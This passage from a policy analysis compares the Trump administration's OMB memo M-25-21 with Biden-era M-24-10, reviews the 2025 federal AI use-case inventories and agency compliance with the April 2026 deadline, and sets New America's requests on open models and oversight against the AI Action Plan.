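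They want policymakers to judge open models by their marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of closed models and publicly available information. If a closed chatbot will give someone the same harmful instructions, the open model adds little danger. They had raised the same issue in March 2024 in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, submitted to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The agency then advised the government, in a report required by Order 14110, not to restrict the release of model weights for the time being. Trump described Biden's order as a barrier to innovation, but it had also produced this advice against regulating. New America cited the advice to the new administration in arguing for investment in open models and against "heavy-handed export controls".

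Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, see benefits in openness but warn that technology giants can use it to entrench their power and that adversaries can use it to save years of work and billions of dollars. Trivedi and Meysenburg accept part of the first point, since a few companies dominate hardware and cloud computing whether or not models are open. New America replied to the second point that restrictions would hurt American developers without holding China back much. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, however, so a government that waits for evidence of marginal risk may get it too late. Trivedi and Meysenburg acknowledge that researchers already have such evidence for computer-generated child sexual abuse material.

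They also wanted lawmakers to require more transparency from the developers of all models, open or closed, including access to training data. New America left this out of its filing. That was probably prudent, since the White House was complaining about burdens on companies, but this part of Trivedi's proposal would have required the most from the largest developers.

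## What replaced the Biden rules, compared with what was asked

On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Order 14179, OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued M-25-21, which rescinded and replaced M-24-10. New America had asked OMB to keep the inventories and the minimum practices. The ACLU and its allies, including OTI, had also defended the notices that agencies had to give people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. Vought kept the inventories and most of the minimum practices, in less detail, and dropped the notices.

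### How M-25-21 works

OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. AI falls into this category if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, their access to services such as housing and credit, their health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A system can qualify even if a person checks its output. OMB also listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, police use of facial recognition, immigration risk assessments and decisions about federal loans. Friedler and Selbst point out that the Biden list's entries on elections and education are gone.

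Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's expected benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, maintain suitable human oversight, offer people a review or appeal when appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. If the agency can't comply, it must stop using the system.

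The signature is a useful addition because it makes a particular person answerable for each system. But OMB wants agencies to assign the job at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably to someone responsible for the programme's results, who may have the most to lose from switching the system off.

OMB also exempted pilot programmes. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's Chief AI Officer must certify it. OMB did not define either limit. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the minimum practices apply only where practicable. The comparable exclusions in M-24-10 covered only evaluating a product before purchase and testing a system under controlled conditions.

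Agencies had 60 days to name or retain a Chief AI Officer, 180 days to publish a compliance plan and a year to document that they followed the minimum practices. The Biden deadline for those practices had passed in December 2024, so the new one, 3 April 2026, gave agencies another sixteen months.

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test for covered AI | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | The same | Kept |
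| Listed uses | Presumed covered if AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | Presumed covered if AI is a principal basis for the decision | Weakened |
| Testing and monitoring | Required, with retesting at least yearly | Required, with no fixed interval for retesting | Mostly kept |
| Discrimination | Compare performance across demographic groups and reduce harmful disparities | Assess effects on civil rights and plan how to reduce them | Weakened |
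| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | No requirement | Dropped |
| Opting out | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped for systems in regular use |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate | Kept |
| Public consultation | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer decides, reports to OMB and publishes a summary | The same | Kept |
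| Inventories | Yearly and public | The same | Kept |

Under these rules, a federal lender's mortgage-screening software is still presumed to be high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions, and a rejected applicant should still be able to get a human review when appropriate. But unless another law requires it, the lender no longer has to tell her that software contributed to the refusal, compare the software's accuracy across ethnic groups, or let her choose to have a person decide instead.

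The loss of notice also weakens the appeal that OMB kept. An applicant who doesn't know that software matched her to a stranger's debts has little reason to ask for a review of the match. She may still appeal if she thinks the refusal was wrong, but she won't know what to challenge.

The change to the list of presumed uses is less visible but may affect more systems. The Biden list used an easier test than "principal basis", which partly met EPIC's objection to that phrase. OMB now applies the stricter "principal basis" test to the list as well. It also made exclusions easier. Young had required the Chief AI Officer to make each exclusion personally and report it to OMB. Now another official can decide and send the Chief AI Officer written documentation, which OMB can ask to see. Agencies must still publish a summary of their reasons.

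### Continuity, civil rights and speed

Friedler and Selbst give the fullest comparison of the two memoranda. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House, so she has a personal stake in their conclusion that Biden's memorandum left a lasting legacy. Others without that connection also saw continuity. Brookings published *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology later said that OMB had retained much of Biden's approach to managing risk.

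Friedler and Selbst think OMB kept so much because agencies need something between a president's broad principles and their own daily procedures. They also suggest more mundane reasons. Some of the same people worked on AI policy under both presidents, and OMB may not have wanted to write a new memorandum and take public comments all over again. Congress had also limited OMB's choices. In M-25-21, OMB cited the AI in Government Act as requiring the memorandum and the Advancing American AI Act as requiring the inventories. OMB therefore agreed with the legal argument about inventories that New America had borrowed from the coalition.

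They see two main changes. OMB shifted from protecting individuals towards regulating risk, and it gave less priority to addressing discrimination. OTI had praised Biden in 2023 for combining the rights-based and risk-based approaches, so the first change undid part of what it had welcomed. OMB kept some individual protections, however. It now has one category, so the appeal requirement also covers systems that M-24-10 treated only as safety-impacting.

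The second change is that OMB now mentions only unlawful discrimination, whereas Young had told agencies to reduce harmful bias even where no law prohibited it. The words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear in the memorandum. Friedler and Selbst concede that some cuts may only have removed repetition, since the new text is about a third shorter, but they think OMB probably meant to weaken these protections. They also cite Trump's Order 14281, in which he rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because it harms one group more than another. That theory is important for software, which can disadvantage a group without using race or sex as an input.

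In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, written for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Mariah Wildgen accepted that OMB had reaffirmed its commitment to trust, safety and fairness, but objected that it had left out explicit language on civil rights enforcement and transparency. She was right about civil rights testing. Her complaint about transparency applies more to the missing notices than to the inventories and waiver summaries, which OMB kept.

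The administration argued that it could keep the important protections and remove the delay. The White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, who blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" and said that the new policies would increase public trust. Vought told agencies to keep safeguards in proportion to the risk, and to consider the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it. The second instruction is sensible because not using AI can also harm people, for example by leaving a backlog of benefit claims.

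Evidence supports part of this argument. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on interviews with current and former federal technologists, lists procurement among the obstacles to adoption, along with funding, a shortage of skilled staff and a culture that avoids risk. It also lists low public trust, which supports New America's claim that trust affects adoption but doesn't show that a particular safeguard would increase trust. The administration may have caused some delay itself, since its job cuts in early 2025 probably removed some recently hired AI specialists.

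But the goal of reducing delay doesn't explain every cut. Comparing a model's accuracy across groups takes time and data, and so does maintaining a human alternative, but adding a sentence about software to a refusal letter the agency already sends would take very little work.

### What agencies disclosed

OMB's inventory for 2025 listed 3,611 uses of AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 2024 total of 1,757, which makes the rise 105%. Brookings starts from a larger 2024 total and puts the rise at 69%. Both figures partly reflect changes in reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mostly because it began to report research and development. Without NASA, the inventory would still have grown by about 1,000 uses.

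The inventories survived, as New America had asked, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to report every high-impact use individually. The Federation of American Scientists' letter had requested that the inventories stay as detailed as before, but Friedler told FedScoop that some agencies had published less than in 2024, and that the Department of Veterans Affairs in particular had given less detail on how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses. New America had also requested disclosure about DOGE, but Brookings notes that the inventories leave out AI deployed through DOGE.

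Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, about 12% of the total. In 2024, 351 uses, about 16%, were classed as rights- or safety-impacting. The share fell partly because of NASA's research projects, few of which affect anyone directly. Brookings avoided this problem by comparing more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of the uses in the Biden categories, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained one.

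That is fairly consistent, but some of the 32 were important. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded systems included software that helps FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. But triage software can affect which threats an agent looks at first, even if it never decides to open an investigation.

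Agencies also put 110 uses in a new class for AI that was on OMB's list but that they had decided was not high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler said it was easier to tell whether AI was part of the decision-making process than whether it was the principal basis. Criticism of the phrase also applies to M-24-10, which used it in its basic definition but not in its list.

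### Compliance and waivers

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, its report on how agencies handled the April 2026 deadline. The Department of Labor said it had applied all the practices and had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. These cases suggest the rule still had some force, because agencies changed or stopped systems as the deadline arrived.

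Results at other agencies were patchier. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security, which was partly shut down at the time, was using Mobile Fortify, an app with which agents photograph people and identify them by searching a biometric database. The app's safeguards were among those outsiders most wanted to check.

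The Department of Energy avoided the requirements for its two deployed high-impact uses by relabelling them. One was Microsoft's Copilot for office work, a general writing assistant that plausibly was never the principal basis for a decision about anyone. The Environmental Protection Agency also avoided the requirements for a records management system by relabelling it.

OMB's government-wide file contains many blanks. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally rebuilt from the file in August 2026, lists an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. Agencies were still working on one for 78, considered it inapplicable for 34 and gave no answer for 317. The tally includes systems that agencies had not yet deployed, and it may miss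 updates on agencies' own websites. A blank doesn't prove that an agency did nothing, but the inventories were supposed to let outsiders tell a careful agency from one that ignored the rule, and they can't do that when the form is empty.

Waivers have mattered much less than the Brennan Center and other critics feared. FedScoop found hardly any in use. In one case, the Energy Department's Chief AI Officer waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department didn't class as high-impact. The scarcity of waivers doesn't show that agencies were following the rules closely, because a waiver needs a written justification and leaving a field blank needs no paperwork. Relabelling a system takes some paperwork but removes every requirement at once. OTI and its allies were right to worry about officials' discretion, but so far agencies have used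 it mainly to decide which systems to cover.

### The two action plans

New America's other requests depended mostly on the AI Action Plan. On 22 July 2025, the day before the administration released it, OTI joined other organisations in signing the People's AI Action Plan, which called for public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all. New America announced the signing in OTI's name, without quoting Trivedi. In March, New America had argued from Trump's own goals and his first-term record. By signing a rival plan, OTI addressed the public as much as the White House. Because OTI signed before the official plan came out, its signature can't be read as a judgment of that plan's details.

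The official plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, gave New America some of what it wanted on technical institutions. In June, the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but kept it within NIST. Under the plan, the centre would evaluate advanced models, with an emphasis on national security. That preserved a public body able to test AI, as New America had asked, though with less attention to fairness. NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, contrary to New America's argument that fairness was not a political agenda.

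On the same day, Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI", telling agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order concerned the political content of a model's output and did not replace the lost test for discrimination, though an agency may reasonably want a chatbot that doesn't slant its answers.

The plan supported NAIRR, the shared computing programme, and called for a lean, lasting organisation to run it. New America had wanted Congress to act, which would protect the programme better because a later administration can abandon a plan.

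New America came closest to getting what it asked for on open models, the subject Trivedi had written about under his own name. The plan encouraged open-source and open-weight AI, partly because start-ups and researchers could use it without depending on a closed provider. It aimed its tougher export controls at chips and chipmaking equipment, and left developers to decide whether to release their models. It did not adopt Trivedi and Meysenburg's proposal to make all developers disclose more about their models, whether open or closed.
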